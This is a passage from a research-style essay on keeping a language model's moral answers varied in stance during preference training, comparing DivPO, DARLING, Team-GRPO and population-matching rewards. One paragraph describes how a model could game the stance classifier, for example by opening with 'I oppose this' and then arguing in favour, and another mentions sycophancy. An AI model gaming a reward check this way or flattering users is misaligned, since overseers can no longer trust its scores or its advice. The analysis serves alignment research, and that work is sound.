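A developer could adapt DivPO by choosing the good answer with the rarest stance instead of the rarest wording. The classifier that Bhatia and colleagues used could be a starting point for identifying stances, since two of the researchers agreed with it on 92% of 100 sampled answers. With this change, DivPO would choose "No, to protect colleagues" from the earlier pool of six answers about the nurse at ρ = 0.4, but at ρ = 0.3 that answer would still fail the quality test. Comparing quality only among answers with the same stance would let it pass, but might also admit a poor argument when that stance had no better one.

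DARLING clusters answers by meaning, but the same classifier could group them by stance instead. Each answer's difference score would then be the share of other answers that take a different stance.

Both changes require the model to produce the minority view. Zhang, Milli and colleagues made this more likely by prompting a model to write four responses together that represented diverse values. The share of sets with at least one traditional response rose from 15% to 60%, and the share with at least one survival-oriented response rose from 30% to 53%. Preference data built from such sets also helped models learn these values under every training method they tested.

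The stance classifier's three labels include "neutral", so a model could get credit for variety by adding vague answers. Rewarding varied stances would also favour opposing answers on questions where almost nobody has a good reason to disagree, such as whether slavery was wrong. Neither method has a target for how often each stance should appear.

Gao and colleagues used a reward that does set a target. Let t be the share of people who take a stance and π the share of the model's answers that take it. Each answer earns 2t minus the fraction of the other answers with the same stance. Averaged over the model's answers, this equals

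Σt² − Σ(π − t)²

which is largest when π equals t for every stance. If people divide 70/30, a model that always takes the majority view averages 0.40, one that divides 90/10 averages 0.50, and one that divides 70/30 averages 0.58. *ACE-Align* (2026) includes a similar reward, which is positive when a model gives an answer less often than survey respondents do. Its DPO comparison always prefers the more common of two survey answers, so it would treat a 51/49 division like a 99/1 division.

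Even with the right reward, the training algorithm can produce the wrong mix of answers. By Gao and colleagues' formula, ordinary GRPO with eight answers would turn the 70/30 division into about 97/3, while Team-GRPO would preserve it. A larger diversity bonus may not help. In their tests on open-ended requests with two answers per prompt, raising the bonus's weight from 0.25 to 2 made GRPO's answers more alike, and the average distance between them fell from 0.193 to 0.147.

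The model could also exploit the classifier. It might begin with "I oppose this" and then argue in favour, or learn one stock argument for each side. Agreement on 100 ordinary answers does not show how well the classifier would perform once training has rewarded the model for finding the classifier's mistakes. Measuring reasons as well as stances would discourage stock arguments but, as in the DARLING examples, rewarding several reasons for the majority's verdict could make the minority's verdict less common.

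### Three different aims

A developer has to decide which kind of variety to preserve before choosing how to measure it. *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models* (2026), a survey of the field, examines which human differences survive each kind of training. Losses that compare distributions may preserve how often each answer appears, such as a split in which 70% of people support legal assisted dying and 30% oppose it. Rewards that depend on a group may preserve differences between groups.

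**Matching a population's shares.** If 70% of a population supported assisted dying and 30% opposed it, the model would support it in 70% of its answers and oppose it in 30%. Team-GRPO and Spectrum Tuning aim for this on survey questions. Matching shares is useful for simulating a survey or studying public opinion, but someone who asks only once sees only one side. The developer must also choose which population to match, since the shares could be very different in another country.

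One aim is to cover every reasonable view within each answer, so that every user receives the arguments on both sides, as Fu and colleagues intend. This can conflict with rewarding differences between answers. If eight answers all explain both sides equally well, DARLING's classifier may put them in one cluster, and each would then receive a reward of zero, while one-sided answers would earn more. In *Magic, Madness, Heaven, Sin*, Dhingra (2026) separates these two kinds of variety and notes that current models tend to combine perspectives within an answer at the expense of differences between answers.

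A model could vary its verdict between users at random or according to each user's values. *Reasoning Boosts Opinion Alignment in LLMs* (2026) takes the second approach, using GRPO to train models to reason and then give a particular person's survey answer. The main reward depends on the answer alone, so a model can earn it with reasons that the person would reject. Dhingra adds that a model should stay consistent with each user's established preferences, but that too much adaptation becomes sycophancy, where the model agrees with whatever the user believes.

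*Distributionally-Verifiable Rewards for Human-Behavior Simulation* (2026) presents a method that balances accuracy for individual respondents against matching the answers of whole groups.

### When one verdict has better support

Varying the verdict makes advice less accurate when the arguments favour one side. Suppose that, given everything known about the nurse's case, there is a 70% chance that she should report the error. A model that always recommends reporting has a 70% chance of being right. If it gave each verdict in proportion to its chance of being right, it would be right 0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3 = 58% of the time. Two nurses in identical situations could also receive opposite advice purely by chance. Matching public opinion would not solve this, because surveys measure how many people hold a view, not how well they can defend it.

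Dhingra likewise argues that the value of variety depends on the purpose of a question. When someone asks how to manage severe chronic pain, a model should be consistent about medical facts and dangerous doses but offer a range of treatments. A moral question can also require both consistency and variety, since it may depend on facts that stay the same whatever people's opinions are.

The reply is that a reward model's scores can't supply the 70%, because they also reflect style. The calculation also considers only one user at a time. If a model always gives the same verdict and that verdict is wrong, everyone who asks gets the same wrong advice, whereas varied verdicts would let some users hear the better argument.

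But users can hear that argument without receiving a random verdict, because a model can recommend the better-supported action and explain the best objection to it. The case for variety therefore supports varied reasons more clearly than varied verdicts. The case for varied verdicts is stronger when careful arguments for both sides are about equally good, as they seem to be for many of *MoReBench*'s dilemmas, because varying the verdict then does each user little harm.
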